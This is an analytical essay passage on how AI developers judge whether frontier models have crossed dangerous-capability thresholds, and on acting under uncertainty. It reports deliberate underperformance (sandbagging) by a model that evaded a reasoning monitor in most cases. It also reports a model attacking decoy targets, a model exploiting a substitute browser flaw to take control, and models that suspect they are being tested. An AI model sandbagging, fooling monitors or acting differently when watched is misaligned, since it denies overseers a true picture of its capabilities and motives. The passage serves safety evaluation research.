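Real systems develop different abilities at different rates, but the view assumes a single level of ability that rises past the threshold and later past the experts. Astra already scores more than twice as high as the average virologist at troubleshooting, while OpenAI judges it to be well short of designing new threats. A system could surpass experts at one dangerous skill long before anyone considers it near a threshold.

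There is a good reply to this for systems that work alone. If a project needs five skills, the system can't finish it until its weakest skill is good enough. That skill is the furthest from superhuman, so experts can still judge it. They can therefore tell whether the system has crossed the threshold, even if they have lost track of how good its other four skills are.

The reply fails when somebody else can supply the missing skill. A criminal who is already good at avoiding detection could gain from Astra's skill at exploitation even though it is much weaker at evasion. A system may also use one skill to get around a weakness in another. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra received a description of a browser flaw and failed to exploit it. It then recalled a different flaw, built an attack from that and took control. An expert who judged only its work on the assigned flaw would have recorded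 a failure.

### What "not yet" requires

Developers still face the problem of establishing an upper bound on a model's capabilities whenever they declare it below a threshold. The positive cybersecurity findings above rest on working attacks, while the negative findings rest on tests that the models failed.

Failing a few tests can be weak evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability. A model that could solve a third of challenges like Irregular's seven hardest would still fail all seven about 6% of the time, so seven failures don't show that its true success rate is close to zero. A model that broke into a third of the world's best-defended systems would clearly be dangerous.

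A model could also fail on purpose. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, its score fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that reads the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of those by the previous model, Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model did this without being told to. It didn't find that Astra had tried. Even so, a finding that Astra is below a threshold now depends partly on its motives. That isn't true of a finding that it is above one, because a model can't make a broken exploit work by pretending.

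Defenders of the fourth view can reply that experts know the steps of a known attack, so they know what to train the model on and what to test. This is a reason to trust negative findings about known weapons more than those about new ones.

### How long the window lasts

Experts may soon be unable to judge even the capabilities they can judge now. OpenAI released its first model treated as High in cybersecurity in February 2026 and named its first Critical one in September. It has since retired both of its tests for the High level because the leading models had saturated them, and it is considering retiring two of its four biology tests for the same reason. METR, whose time-horizon measurements might have given independent warning, is also running out of long tasks.

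The thresholds also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updates to the company's thresholds for automated AI research and novel weapons. Companies have good reasons to improve definitions they wrote before anyone had built such models. But when definitions and models change during the same months, outsiders find it harder to tell whether a model's status changed because of the model or the definition.

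This pace affects slow tests most. Hong's trial ran in the summer of 2025, and its results appeared in February 2026. If models with new abilities arrive every two or three months, the results of a trial like this will nearly always be about models that developers have already replaced. A developer could run overlapping trials, starting one as soon as each new model is ready, but it would still have to make each release decision before seeing the results.

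### Acting before anyone is sure

Developers don't have to wait for proof. Let p be the probability that a model has crossed a threshold, C the cost of stronger safeguards, and L the loss to be expected if the model has crossed and the safeguards are missing. Acting is worthwhile when

p × L > C, or equivalently p > C/L.

If crossing the threshold without precautions would do 50 times as much harm as the precautions themselves, the developer should take them as soon as the probability that a model has crossed it exceeds 2%. Experts who can't tell whether the model has crossed the threshold may still be able to judge that the probability is above 2%.

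For example, Mowshowitz reports that the system card for Mythos 5.2 estimates that progress has sped up by a factor of 1.88, and that the estimate reached 2 or more in 32 of 100 repeated fits to the data. That result isn't exactly a 32% probability, and it doesn't measure how much of the speed-up is due to AI. But 32% is still far above any reasonable cut-off if the danger is serious. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic should have treated the model as crossing the threshold, and by this reasoning he is right, even if the true figure turns out to be 1.8.

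Companies have sometimes acted this way. OpenAI restricted work on Astra more than three weeks before it was confident that the model was Critical. At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pre-training its next model from November to January. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that he called the delay preventive, not a response to any incident. Anthropic wants the time to protect its models from theft and raise its alignment standards before training begins.

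Precaution burdens the company with delays and blocked legitimate users, while the public would bear most of the loss from an attack. A company that counts only its own share of L will therefore act too late. OpenAI expected Astra's first safeguards to slow down more legitimate work than it wanted, and a rival with looser rules might win those customers. This burden can shrink over time. Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocked requests with Fable 5.2, the more restricted version of Mythos 5.2, than with the version before it, and says the protection is just as strong.

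Safeguards adopted as a precaution are also likely to become permanent. If a developer must act whenever p exceeds 2%, it can drop the safeguards only when somebody shows that p is 2% or less, and a trial that can't detect a doubling in novices' success won't show that. Permanent safeguards may be acceptable for biological weapons, but the threshold would no longer separate dangerous models from safe ones.

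Once a developer has acted, it has to show that the safeguards work. OpenAI says safeguards at the Critical level have to stop criminals from using the model and stop the model from attacking anyone unasked. Testers can try to get past the blocks on criminals and count how often they succeed, but whether the model would attack on its own is a question about its motives. OpenAI has some evidence on this from tests modelled on the Hugging Face attack, in which Sol went after decoy targets 56% of the time and Astra never did. But Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model did, which makes behaviour in such tests a weaker guide to behaviour outside them.
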